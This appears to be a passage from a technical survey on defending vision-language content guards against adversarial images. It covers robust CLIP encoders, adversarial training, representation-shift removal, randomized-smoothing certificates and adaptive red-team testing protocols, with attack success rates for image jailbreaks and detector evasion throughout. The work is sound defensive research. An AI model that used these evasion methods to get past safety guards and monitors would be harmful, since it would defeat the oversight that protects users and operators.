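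FARE needs no labels because it trains the new encoder to keep each image's embedding close to the one the original encoder produced. Schlarmann and colleagues used ImageNet photos without their labels, and two passes through them took about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP. Since clean images keep roughly their old embeddings, an operator can put the new encoder into an existing model without retraining the rest.

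They also prove that if an embedding of length r moves by a distance d, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 2d/r. The handgun photo's embedding has length 3 and a cosine of 0.89 with "a handgun", and the crude guard's threshold was 0.8. The guard will therefore still flag the photo as long as no perturbation moves the embedding by more than about 0.13. But FARE doesn't guarantee any such limit, because the search during training takes only ten steps and may miss the worst perturbation, and the encoder may behave differently on new images.

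### What robust CLIP costs

Schlarmann and colleagues trained one version of FARE at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and another at 4/255. On unaltered images from 13 datasets other than ImageNet, ordinary CLIP averaged 73.1% accuracy, compared with 67.0% and 61.1% for the two FARE versions. TeCoA lost more accuracy, scoring 60.0% and 54.2%. Under perturbations of 4/255, ordinary CLIP scored zero and the FARE version trained at that budget scored 32.4%.

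That version lost accuracy unevenly, falling from 77.9% to 63.8% on identifying car models and from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite photos. When LLaVA used it to answer questions about text in photos, LLaVA's score fell from 37.1% to 27.6%. These losses would worry a guard's operator more than the average loss, because a guard may have to tell a replica pistol from a real one or read a request printed in a picture.

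The protection also weakens beyond the training budget. The version trained at 2/255 scored 43.1% at that budget but only 20.5% at 4/255.

In another test, the attacker tried to make LLaVA write an exact sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. At 4/255, the attack worked in all 150 trials when LLaVA used ordinary CLIP, but never when it used the FARE version trained at that budget. Schlarmann and colleagues had white-box access to the defended model and ran each search for 10,000 steps, so the result is good evidence that FARE resists these attacks within that budget. Malik and colleagues later ran similar attacks at 8/255 on a FARE encoder that they had retrained for larger images, and most succeeded.

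The jailbreak results look better than one would expect from this. The table shows how many of 40 harmful prompts LLaVA answered.

| Perturbation size | With ordinary CLIP | With FARE trained at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 |

A perturbation eight times the size used in training let the attacker succeed on only three more prompts, although one no larger than those used in training roughly halved the encoder's classification accuracy. This difference may arise partly because a jailbreak image has to do more than make the model misrecognise a picture, but the search for such images may also have been too weak. Schlarmann and colleagues computed the images against each defended model, but they used an existing attack. They call the test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness.

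### Sim-CLIP's jailbreak results

Sim-CLIP+, by Hossain and Imteaj, also needs no labels. It compares the embedding **p** of a perturbed image with the embedding **c** of the clean one, using the encoder in training for both:

L = −½ [cos(**p**, fixed(**c**)) + cos(**c**, fixed(**p**))]

Here "fixed" means that the training program treats that embedding as a constant. Otherwise, the encoder could reach a perfect score by giving every image the same embedding. FARE doesn't have this problem, because its targets come from a frozen encoder and differ from image to image.

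Hossain and Imteaj trained their encoder with perturbations of up to 4/255 and tested it with LLaVA. The table shows attack success rates for the version of LLaVA based on Llama 2. The first row uses a single image, perturbed by up to 16/255, with 25 harmful instructions. The other two rows use HADES images, which contain harmful pictures and printed words as well as perturbations.

| Attack | Ordinary CLIP | FARE | JailGuard | Sim-CLIP+ |
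|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed image | 28.0% | 18.3% | 21.0% | 15.0% |
| HADES, violence | 84.0% | 74.5% | 65.0% | 64.1% |
| HADES, toxic content | 82.0% | 76.3% | 61.0% | 73.3% |

With 25 instructions, each counts for four percentage points, so the gap between FARE and Sim-CLIP+ in the first row is less than one instruction. Attack success rates on HADES remain high for every defence. This makes sense because a robust encoder should accurately represent a harmful picture or a printed request, which can help the attacker.

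None of these attacks was adaptive. Hossain and Imteaj computed the images on other models, mainly MiniGPT-4, and never on a model that used Sim-CLIP+. Schlarmann and colleagues' captioning tests show how much this matters. They used CIDEr, which measures how closely captions match ones written by people. LLaVA with FARE scored 105 on images computed against LLaVA's ordinary encoder, but only 41 on images computed against the FARE version itself. Hossain and Imteaj also list "obfuscating gradients" among their method's benefits, but obscured gradients can make a search for damaging perturbations fail even though those perturbations still exist.

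Their results on ordinary tasks are also surprisingly good. LLaVA's captioning score rose from 121.9 to 122.3 with one language model and fell from 118.9 to 115.3 with another. When Malik and colleagues retrained Sim-CLIP for larger images, the captioning score on the same collection fell from 121.3 to 106.8, and accuracy on questions about text in photos fell from 42.9% to 24.9%. The settings differ, but an operator can probably expect a noticeable loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

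### Larger robust encoders

FARE and Sim-CLIP+ adjust an already trained encoder and try to preserve its original embeddings. Malik and colleagues argue that this limits how robust the encoder can become. They instead used encoders trained from the start on perturbed web images and captions, then trained the rest of LLaVA to work with them. In their strongest test, the attacker worked against several reference captions or answers and repeated the search on images where earlier attacks had failed. The table gives average CIDEr scores for captions and average accuracy on questions.

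| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, unaltered | Captions, 8/255 | Questions, unaltered | Questions, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| Robust from the start | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

The encoder in the last row is the same size as the CLIP encoder in the first, so size doesn't explain the difference. It loses less accuracy than FARE and withstands perturbations much better. An encoder trained only on perturbed ImageNet photos did worse than FARE, which suggests that captions matter as well as perturbed images. The scores also depend on the strength of the attack. FARE's caption score was 39.0 under a simpler search at the same budget, compared with 13.0 under the stronger attack.

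Models with these encoders also produced much less toxic text under white-box jailbreak attacks, even though they were not trained against jailbreaks. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) had earlier reported similar resilience with a large robust encoder.

Other recent work tries to improve the fine-tuning methods that need less compute, mostly by changing the text. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) traces TeCoA's overfitting to its reliance on class names and uses better text to guide training. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) found that perturbations computed against a simple cosine similarity may stop fooling CLIP when richer descriptions replace the original text, which makes these perturbations less useful for training an encoder. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains several copies of CLIP and keeps their embeddings aligned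 to combine the strengths of different training methods.

These papers mostly measure image classification. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, one CLIP encoder correctly classified an average of 56.1% of unaltered images across 14 collections, and 33.6% under strong attacks with perturbations of just 1/255. A guard with that accuracy would be little use, though deciding whether an image is harmful may be easier than choosing among hundreds of classes.

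### Training the guard on perturbed images

Chi and colleagues recommended training Llama Guard 3 Vision on perturbed inputs. For a guard with weights θ, an image x, accompanying text t and correct verdict y, adversarial training looks for the weights that minimise the average of

maximum over δ of −log P_θ(y | x + δ, t)

Adversarial training first finds a perturbation that makes the correct verdict unlikely, then adjusts the guard to give the correct verdict anyway. It should do this for both harmful and harmless images. If it perturbed only the harmful ones, the guard could learn to treat the perturbation as a sign of harm, which would make false alarms easier to induce.

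Few tests of dedicated guards have been published, but results for LLaVA are relevant because it is built much like a generative guard. Malik and colleagues found, as Wang and colleagues had, that adversarial training fails if the model has an ordinary CLIP encoder. The caption score on unaltered images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and scores under attack were still zero. A developer who fine-tunes a guard on top of an ordinary encoder could therefore lose accuracy without making the guard more robust.

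With the encoder that was already robust, the same training raised accuracy on questions under attack from 25.9% to 30.2% and the caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5. On unaltered images, accuracy fell from 51.9% to 49.4% and the caption score from 96.1 to 92.1. The training worked best when it changed only the connector and language model. When it also changed the encoder, the caption score under attack fell to 35.1, presumably because the short training undid some of what the encoder had learned.

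Training used perturbations of up to 4/255 and testing used perturbations of up to 8/255, so these gains extend to larger perturbations than those used in training. The white-box attack used the trained model's own gradients. Finding each training perturbation took three search steps, each with a forward and backward pass through the model, so training needs roughly four times as much compute as usual. Five steps gave no further improvement.

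### Removing the jailbreak-related shift

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, change the answering model's hidden states and leave the pixels and the encoder unchanged. They noticed that models often include a safety warning when answering requests they should have refused. They concluded that the model detects the harm but that adding an image moves its hidden state away from the region where it refuses.

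Their defence, JRS-Rem, needs a "jailbreak direction" **d** for each layer. To find it, the team averages the hidden states from 50 harmful requests that the model answered, subtracts the average from 50 that it refused, and scales the result to length 1. For a new request, the defence runs the model with and without the image and takes the difference, **Δ**, between the two hidden states. It then computes

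s = **Δ** · **d**

and, if s / ‖**Δ**‖ is greater than 0.2, subtracts s**d** from the hidden state before the model writes its first token. Suppose **d** is (1, 0, 0) and the image shifts the hidden state by (3, 4, 0). Then s is 3 and the ratio is 3/5 = 0.6, so the defence removes (3, 0, 0) and keeps (0, 4, 0), which may hold ordinary information about the picture. A shift of (0.4, 4, 0) has a ratio of about 0.1, and the defence leaves it unchanged.

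On HADES requests with pictures and printed keywords, JRS-Rem cut LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate from 84.9% to 12.4%. Removing an equally large component in a random direction left it at 84.2%. When Wei and colleagues instead added a shift along **d** to requests that the model had refused, it answered up to 80% of them. A random shift of the same size worked at most 1.6% of the time. These experiments are good evidence that the direction affects refusal and isn't just correlated with it.

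The defence had little effect on ordinary use. LLaVA's score on MM-Vet fell from 32.1 to 31.6, and its scores on two other benchmarks didn't change. The defence needs two extra passes through the input, which take little time compared with writing a long answer. It also needs access to the hidden states, so customers who can use a model only through an online service can't add it. It may be less necessary for newer models. Qwen3-VL answered 2.4% of the same kind of HADES requests without the defence and 0.9% with it.

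JRS-Rem did less well when the harmful content was only in the image. On such requests from HADES, the attack success rate against LLaVA fell from 67.0% to 35.3%, although the result for InternVL, a larger model, was 3.6%. JRS-Rem also wouldn't help if a perturbation made the encoder misrecognise the picture, because the model would then detect nothing harmful in the request. A version adapted for a guard would probably have the same limitation.

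Wei and colleagues ran an adaptive white-box test of JRS-Rem on LLaVA. The attacker knew the defence's directions, threshold and rule, and computed one patch that covered the top quarter of 100 different images. An attack that ignored the defence succeeded 79% of the time without JRS-Rem and 12% with it. Three versions of the adaptive attack succeeded 14%, 6% and 12% of the time.

One of these adaptive attacks did worse than the attack that ignored the defence, even though an adaptive attacker could always have used the simpler patch, so the search probably didn't find the best patches. A single patch also had to work on all 100 images, while a real attacker can compute a perturbation for one image and one request. The 14% is therefore a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

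### Certificates from randomized smoothing

All of these results depend on how hard someone searched for a perturbation that works. A certificate does not depend on the search, because it is a proof that no perturbation within a given size changes the decision on a given input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) described a way to get one for almost any classifier, including large networks.

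The method makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of each copy, and runs the guard on all of them. The most common verdict becomes the final one. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets that verdict, and p is more than half, then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33.

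The formula comes from the case where the guard's boundary is flat and the attacker moves the image straight towards it. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the same side as the image, the image is 2.33σ from the boundary. Moving it that far puts it on the boundary, where the copies split evenly and the majority is about to change. Cohen and colleagues proved that a flat boundary is the worst case, so with the same p and a boundary of any other shape, the attacker has to move the image at least as far.

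With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of

(8/255) × √150,528 ≈ 12.2

The certificate covers less than a tenth of that. Spread evenly over the image, a norm of 1.16 allows a change of about 0.76 colour steps per value. The certificate also covers full eight-step changes to any set of about 1,370 values, which is less than 1% of the values in the image.

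More noise would increase the radius, but to reach 12.2 at p = 0.99, σ would have to be about 5.2, more than five times the range from black to white, and nothing of the picture would remain. Even σ = 0.5 is 127 colour steps, so an ordinary guard would fail on most of the noisy copies. Developers can train the guard on noisy images or put a denoiser in front of it. The proof still holds with a denoiser, because the denoiser and the guard together form one classifier. Diffusion purification with a single noisy copy has no such proof.

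The guard can't test every possible noisy copy, so it estimates p from a sample. If 1,000 copies all get the same verdict, the operator can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23. Running more copies helps only slightly, since even 100,000 matching verdicts raise the radius only to about 1.9. Each copy needs its own pass through the encoder, so even 1,000 copies would be far too slow for most chat services.

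### What would make certificates useful for guards

Shrinking the image first would let a certificate of the same radius cover a larger change to each value. If a guard reduces each picture to 64 × 64 pixels by averaging, no value in the small version can change by more than the budget for the large one, and only 12,288 values remain. A radius of 1.16 then covers about 2.7 colour steps per value instead of 0.76. However, the smaller image loses detail, and a pistol in the corner of a room may be only two or three pixels wide. Certified accuracy was low in Tramèr's comparison even on CIFAR-10 thumbnails.

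A proven limit on how far a perturbation can move an image's embedding might be better still. If someone proved that no perturbation within 8/255 moves the embedding by more than a distance d, Schlarmann and colleagues' inequality would limit the change in every cosine similarity, and a similarity guard would have a certificate without needing thousands of noisy copies. Training on perturbed images reduces the movement in tests but doesn't prove a limit.

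A certificate for small pixel changes doesn't cover cropping or rotation, and a guard can give a certified verdict that is wrong.

Even a small certified radius could be useful in a running service, because the guard can calculate it from the uploaded image alone. If the guard certifies an upload as safe within a radius R, it would also have classified the original image as safe, provided the two differ by no more than R. An operator could therefore accept "safe" verdicts with a large radius and send those with a small one for a slower check. Honest users' borderline pictures would also have small radii, so the extra work would depend on how many of them the service receives.

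## How to test a guard against an attacker who knows it

Certificates cover only tiny changes to an image, so for larger ones a developer has to rely on tests in which someone tries to fool the guard. If nobody succeeds, either the guard is robust or the search was poor. Random testing can easily miss rare failures, and an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of turning up a failure.

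### What makes an attack adaptive

In an adaptive attack, the tester studies how the defence works, considers what might get past it, and builds an attack to do so. Many papers report easier tests instead.

A company that adds a perturbation detector to its content guard could replay published jailbreak images and count how many the detector catches, but the people who made those images had no reason to evade it. In a transfer test, the company computes new images on a different model, which shows what an attacker might manage without access to its system. A white-box test of the content guard alone uses the guard's gradients but ignores the detector. A high attack success rate in any of these tests shows that the defence is weak, but a low rate isn't enough to show that it would stop an attacker who knows how it works.

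An attack is adaptive when it is designed around what the attacker knows of the detector, which is possible even for someone who sees only the system's outputs. White-box access alone doesn't make an attack adaptive, because an attacker who has every weight in the system can still run a standard attack that takes no account of the detector.

Carlini and colleagues consider tests with non-adaptive attacks to be of "very limited utility". They see no justification for studying attackers who don't know that a defence exists. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their study of ten detectors, but only to show that some detectors failed even against this attacker. They now regret not making that purpose clear and discourage others from citing the study in support of such tests.

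Many researchers use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that automatically checks whether its searches have converged. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran it on 1,024 images per model and attributes its popularity to its fixed settings and the variety of its attacks. Fixed settings make image classifiers easy to compare, but they also prevent AutoAttack from adapting to how a new defence works. It is therefore a sensible first test for a guard, but not a sufficient one.

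### One image has to pass every check

Suppose a user sends an image x with a text t, and the answering model writes the answer y. For each request, the evaluator looks for a perturbation δ that meets all of these conditions:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

G(y) = 1

C₁ = C₂ = … = C_k = pass

G is 1 if the answer gives the attacker what they want. C₁ to C_k are the verdicts of every check in the system on the altered image, the text and the answer. The joint failure rate is the share of requests for which a single δ meets every condition. A tester can count only the requests for which the search found such a δ, so the measured rate is a lower bound.

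If the guard and the answering model are tested separately, each test can use a different δ. One perturbation might fool the guard but also mislead the answering model, while another might fool neither. Both components would then seem to have failed, even if no single image defeats the system.

Meta's test of Llama Guard 3 Vision, which found that 70% of harmful prompts and 22% of harmful answers passed at 8/255, shows how uncertain the combined figure is. If the two failures were independent, both checks would fail on

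0.70 × 0.22 ≈ 0.15

or about 15% of conversations. If every conversation that got past the answer check also got past the prompt check, the figure would be 22%. It could also be zero, because 70 and 22 add up to less than 100 and the two groups might not overlap at all.

None of these figures measures a joint attack. Even where both checks failed, they may have failed on different images. In a joint attack, the answering model would also have to write the harmful answer after seeing the altered image, whereas Meta supplied the answer in advance. A longer search might also have found more failures in either test.

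Multiplying the attack success rate by the guard's miss rate can also overstate the danger. For CIDER on LLaVA-1.5, multiplying 60% by 20% gives 12%, but the measured success rate with CIDER running was zero.

In their paper on the text detector Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless calculate joint failure as a product:

joint success = attack success × (1 − detection rate)

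Multiplying the attack success rate against the model by the share of attacks the detector misses gives the correct combined success rate if the detection rate covers only the attacks that succeeded against the model. If it covers all attempts, the formula assumes that the detector is equally likely to catch successful and failed ones. Suppose 50 of 100 attempts jailbreak the model and the detector catches 50. The formula gives 25%, but the true figure is 50% if the detector caught only the failed attempts and zero if it caught only the successful ones. The tester should therefore count the inputs that got past both the model's safety training and the detector, unless the detector catches almost nothing, in which case the two methods give nearly the same result. Zhang and colleagues reported adaptive text attacks that defeated a model's safety training and its detector together in most attempts.

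### Goals, budgets and secrets

A test needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, the claim that a guard resists tampering is false if the attacker may replace the whole picture. A tester can check a more specific claim, such as that the guard misses fewer than 5% of harmful requests after image changes of up to 8/255.

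Testers should also judge a defence by the claim made for it. Cropping the picture might fool the second guard, and the operator would want to know that, but it wouldn't refute a claim that the guard withstands pixel changes of up to 8/255.

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence except a small secret. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, and they apply it by publishing the method and hiding only the key. The secret must be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible to work out by using the system. Random noise that a guard draws afresh for each image meets both conditions. A fixed threshold is a poor secret, because a user who sees enough verdicts can estimate it.

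Two common summaries of the results are the attack's success rate at a fixed budget and the smallest perturbation that works on each image, given as a mean or median over the test set. Suppose five photos of weapons first get past a guard at changes of 1, 2, 3, 9 and 20 colour steps. The success rate at a budget of 8 steps (8/255) is 60%, and the median smallest change is 3 steps. Only the median shows that the guard starts to fail far below the budget.

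### When the search fails and the guard is still weak

Most searches for perturbations follow gradients, so they can miss damaging perturbations when the gradients are useless. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this problem, known as gradient masking.

Shieldstral's score s, for example, depends on how far the raw score for "yes" exceeds the one for "no". Multiplying both raw scores by 1,000 would leave every verdict unchanged, because the larger score would still be larger. But a lead of 1 for "yes" would become a lead of 1,000, and s would differ from 1 by about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds that difference to zero, along with the gradient. A search that follows the gradient of s would then make no progress, and the guard would look perfectly robust although it was exactly as weak as before.

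Athalye and colleagues distinguish gradients that are missing or wrong, gradients that change randomly from run to run, and gradients that vanish or explode because the defence passes the image through a long chain of computations. Several defences for vision-language models are likely to cause these problems. JPEG compression rounds numbers, which leaves no useful gradient. Adding fresh noise makes each gradient partly random, and diffusion purification can run a network hundreds of times in a row. If an ordinary gradient search fails against one of these defences, the tester learns very little, because testers have known since 2018 how to get usable gradients in all three cases.

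The team examined nine defences from the 2018 edition of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness but did not prove it. Seven relied on masked gradients. Attacks designed to get around the masking defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the budgets that the developers had set. The other two defences trained the network on perturbed images. The better of them correctly classified 47% of CIFAR-10 thumbnails under perturbations of about 8/255, and the team found no sign that it masked gradients.

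The following warning signs don't need any knowledge of the defence's internals.

| Test result | Why it suggests a poor search |
|---|---|
| One search step succeeds more often than many steps | The longer search should do at least as well, so it has probably got stuck |
| Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones | The white-box attacker could have used the same attacks |
| Random changes succeed where the gradient search fails | Damaging perturbations exist and the search missed them |
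| Success doesn't rise with the budget | A larger budget allows every smaller perturbation and many more |
| Success stays below 100% with no limit on the change | The attacker could replace the picture with any other |

The last row doesn't always apply to guards that read text, because some prompts are harmful whatever the picture shows. That may be why 18% of prompts were still blocked in Meta's test with no limit on the pixels. A tester could check this by pairing the blocked prompts with a few ordinary photos. If a photo of a beach gets a prompt through, the search should have found an image that works at least as well.

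*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that fixing one line of code was enough to break a more recent defence called Sabre. The paper points out that in Sabre's original evaluation, the network was more accurate against a 100-step attack than against a single-step one, which is the first warning sign in the table. The evaluation included several nearly identical attacks, but no adaptive or gradient-free ones. It also listed a rival defence at 30% accuracy when the correct figure was above 90%.

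### Thirteen defences that had adaptive tests

By 2020 many developers had accepted the advice and were running adaptive attacks on their own defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen such defences and got past all of them, though no single attack would have worked on every one. For each defence, the team read the paper, looked for reasons the defence might still fail, tested those ideas and designed an attack around whichever held up.

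Some of the ideas behind these defences may well improve robustness, and the researchers don't dismiss them, but only a strong adaptive test could show whether they do. Running that test is awkward for developers, who have just spent months making the defence work and must now try as hard as they can to break it. Carlini and colleagues ask them to change their frame of mind completely. An outside team with a reason to break the defence seems more reliable.

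Completing a checklist is no substitute for this effort. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) works through the checklist by Carlini and colleagues item by item, reporting accuracy on unaltered images, success at different attack budgets and convergence. Under adaptive attacks, it lists one attack designed for its own model, as required, but also two general-purpose attacks that predate the defence and so could not have been designed for it.

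Language model defences have the same weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model processes).

### An adaptive test of a CLIP-based detector

Adaptive tests of image guards are still rare. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, September 2026) includes one. The paper studies jailbreaks in which the attacker fills the conversation with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Its defence begins with a harmfulness detector, a small classifier on a CLIP encoder, trained on 520 harmful and 520 harmless inputs. The detector is much like the crude guard in the handgun example, but its weights are learned.

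The detector gives each input a score between 0 and 1. The system answers low-scoring inputs normally and refuses high-scoring ones. For scores in between, it inserts five examples of good behaviour just before the user's request, to counteract the harmful ones.

Testing only the detector would have made the system seem much safer than it was. On its own, the detector missed 3.3% of harmful inputs and wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless ones. When it protected Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B, only 0.3% of image attacks scored low enough to pass untouched. But 25.61% of all the image attacks succeeded, mostly because the inserted examples didn't always stop the model from giving a harmful answer.

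In the adaptive test, the attacker tried to lower the detector's score while keeping the jailbreak effective. The table gives success rates for image attacks. The budget in the top row applies to the adaptive attack.

| Answering model | No defence | Defence, budget 0 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 | Budget 16, robustified detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 67.61% | 33.85% | 49.75% | 56.63% | 61.68% | 53.84% |
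| Qwen3-VL-4B | 63.92% | 31.57% | 46.72% | 53.61% | 59.11% | 51.49% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.65% | 25.61% | 38.21% | 43.71% | 46.80% | 40.79% |
| Kimi-VL | 51.32% | 24.45% | 37.15% | 43.12% | 47.29% | 40.47% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the defence "degrades gracefully", which is generous for Qwen3-VL-4B. Without an adaptive attacker, the defence lowered the attack success rate by 32 percentage points. Against an adaptive attacker with a budget of 16, the reduction was less than 5 points, a loss of about 85% of the protection. With the robustified detector, a version meant to withstand perturbations, the reduction was about 12 points. The defence held up better on Qwen3-VL-8B, where it kept about a third of its effect even with the ordinary detector.

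Attack success rose steadily with the budget for every model, which suggests the search was working. Success was still rising between 8 and 16, so an attacker could probably succeed more often than the figures at 16 show.

The paper doesn't give a unit for the budget. It states its other image budgets as fractions of 255, so 16 presumably means 16/255, but the same column headings also cover attacks on text, which has no colour values. A budget of 0 probably means that the attacker added nothing aimed at the detector. It can't mean unaltered images, because the figures in that column are the same as those for the defence against the paper's standard attack, which already perturbs images by up to 16/255. If the adaptive changes were added to the standard ones, the total change could have been as large as 32/255, which many people would notice.

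The paper describes the attacker as black-box but doesn't report how many queries the attacker made, or whether the attacker saw the detector's score or only the system's behaviour. An attack that needs 50 queries is a much bigger problem for an operator than one that needs 50,000. An attacker with full white-box access would probably do even better.

The number of test requests is missing too. Each standard result averages five runs with different random seeds, which shows how much results vary between runs on the same requests but not how much they would vary with other requests. On Qwen3-VL-4B, the robustified detector lowered attack success by 7.6 points, a gap that could easily be due to chance with 100 requests but almost certainly not with 1,000. Chance is a less likely explanation because the robustified detector did better for all five models in the study and for image, text and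 mixed attacks.

The adaptive test doesn't report how many harmless inputs the robustified detector flagged. A detector that flags more inputs of every kind would also lower the attack success rate. The paper also doesn't specify whether the attacker computed new inputs against the robustified detector or reused inputs computed against the old one. If the attacker reused old inputs, 51.49% is the result of a transfer test.

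### A protocol for an invented guard

Suppose a company runs an app that answers questions about household photos. The app has an input guard, a perturbation detector, an answering model and an output guard. The company wants to claim that fewer than 5% of harmful requests will get a useful answer when someone alters the photo by up to 8/255, and that the system will block no more than 1% of ordinary requests. It writes this claim down before testing so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results.

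The testers score two attacker goals separately: evasion, which means getting a useful answer to a harmful request, and induced false alarms, which means making the app block a stranger's harmless request. For the false-alarm tests, they compute each perturbation without knowing what the stranger will ask.

One team gets white-box access to all four components and knows everything except the random numbers the system draws for each image. A second team gets only black-box access, through an ordinary account. The app closes accounts after 20 blocked requests, so this team must stay within that limit or report how many accounts it used. The white-box result shows how robust the system is, and the black-box result helps the company judge how urgently to fix a weakness.

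Both teams test at perturbation limits of 0, 2, 4, 8 and 16/255. The run at 0 shows how many harmful requests get through with no perturbation, as 21% of prompts did in Meta's test. The white-box team also runs a test with no limit on the pixels, to check for the warning signs. It records how much computing it used and extends the search until more steps no longer raise the success rate. If doubling the steps raises the rate from 12% to 15%, the search needs to run longer.

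Before any attack starts, the company sets its thresholds on one collection of ordinary requests and measures the false positive rate on another. The 1% limit must apply to the whole system, because two checks that each block 1% of ordinary requests could together block 2%. The thresholds then stay fixed. If the company changes a component, it must bring the false positive rate back to 1% before comparing attack success rates.

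Setting a guard's alarm threshold on too few harmless prompts leaves its false alarm rate uncertain. For the Manifold Trajectory Kinetics tests, Zhang and colleagues set thresholds so that 5% of 200 harmless prompts would trigger an alarm. Such a threshold depends on only ten prompts, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. A 1% limit would depend on only two of the 200. With 30 false alarms in 3,000 ordinary requests, the 95% interval is about 0.7% to 1.4%, which is tolerable.

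People then look at a random sample of the successful images. Some viewers see an altered photo next to the original and say which is which, and others see only the altered photo and describe it. If an altered photo of a kitchen knife now looks like a wooden spoon, passing it was correct, and the testers remove it from the count.

An evasion attempt succeeds only if a single image gets past every check and the user receives a useful answer. The request counts as a system failure if any attack in the test succeeds, since a real attacker would use whichever attack worked. The testers also record which component stopped each unsuccessful attempt, then switch the components off one at a time and repeat the attacks. If the success rate stays the same without the detector, the detector only adds computation and false alarms. If the results are surprisingly good, the testers also check them with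 Tramèr's conversion from detection rates to the accuracy of an ordinary classifier.

Finally, the testers tell the company what they found and give it time to respond before they publish. The published version should include the claim, the access, the budgets, the number of queries, the computing time and every success rate, but it doesn't need ready-made attack images. If the guard's weights are public, delaying publication is less useful, because the company can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

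### How many requests to test

A success rate from a sample comes with a margin of error. If a share p of n requests succeeds, one standard formula for the 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For 70 successes in 100 requests, it runs from about 60% to 78%. A second guard that failed on 60 of another 100 requests might not be any better than the first.

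Testing both guards on the same requests makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that 15 requests get past only the first guard, 5 get past only the second, and both guards give the same result on the rest. The difference is again ten points, but if the guards were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur only about 4% of the time.

If no attack succeeds in 100 tests, the true success rate could still be about 3%. With a true success rate of q, the chance of seeing no successes in 100 tests is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% when q is 3%. By the same standard, ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 tests without a success, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

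Even a 3% success rate could matter if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance, an attacker would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Attempts on the same guard aren't independent, so the testers should allow a set number of attempts per request and count how many requests get past the guard within that limit.

The company in the example tests 600 harmful requests, and 90 of them (15%) get through at 8/255. The interval is about 12% to 18%, so the company's claim of less than 5% is wrong. If only 12 had got through, the interval would have been about 1% to 3.5%, and the claim would have held for this particular attack. The interval accounts for chance in which requests the testers chose, but not for attacks they didn't think of, so testing more requests can't make up for a weak search for attacks.

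### What current benchmarks leave out

Public benchmarks already provide some of these tests. OmniSafeBench-MM, a toolbox by Jia and colleagues, includes 13 attacks and 15 defences and covers 50 categories of risk. It measures what reaches the user with a defence in place, which is the right measure of evasion.

OmniSafeBench-MM uses stricter scoring than a simple safe/unsafe label. A judge rates each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 10, how well it fulfils the request from 1 to 5, and its level of detail from 1 to 5. An attack succeeds only if all three scores are at least 3. If a model agrees to a dangerous request but answers only in generalities, the answer scores too low on detail and the attack counts as a failure. Attack success rates from OmniSafeBench-MM will therefore tend to be lower than those from papers that count any harmful answer as a success.

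The published results contain no test of a guard against perturbed pixels. Jia and colleagues ran five white-box attacks that perturb images, but only on MiniGPT-4 with no defence. Those attacks succeeded between 15.40% and 62.93% of the time. The researchers tested 13 guards and other external defences on GPT-4o with four black-box attacks, none of which was designed around the defence it faced.

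They also don't report how often the defences block harmless requests. Against MML, an attack that disguises the request, Llama Guard 4 lowered the success rate only from 56.60% to 55.67%, while another guard, QGuard, lowered it to 0.13%. The results don't show whether QGuard is very good at recognising this attack or blocks most inputs that look unusual.

Benchmarks could easily add the missing false positive rates. Adaptive attacks are harder to include, because a benchmark is fixed and an adaptive attack has to change with each new defence. A benchmark could still supply the harmful and harmless requests, the budgets and the scoring rules, and then publish the strongest known attack against each guard. An old guard's score would then get worse as people found better attacks.
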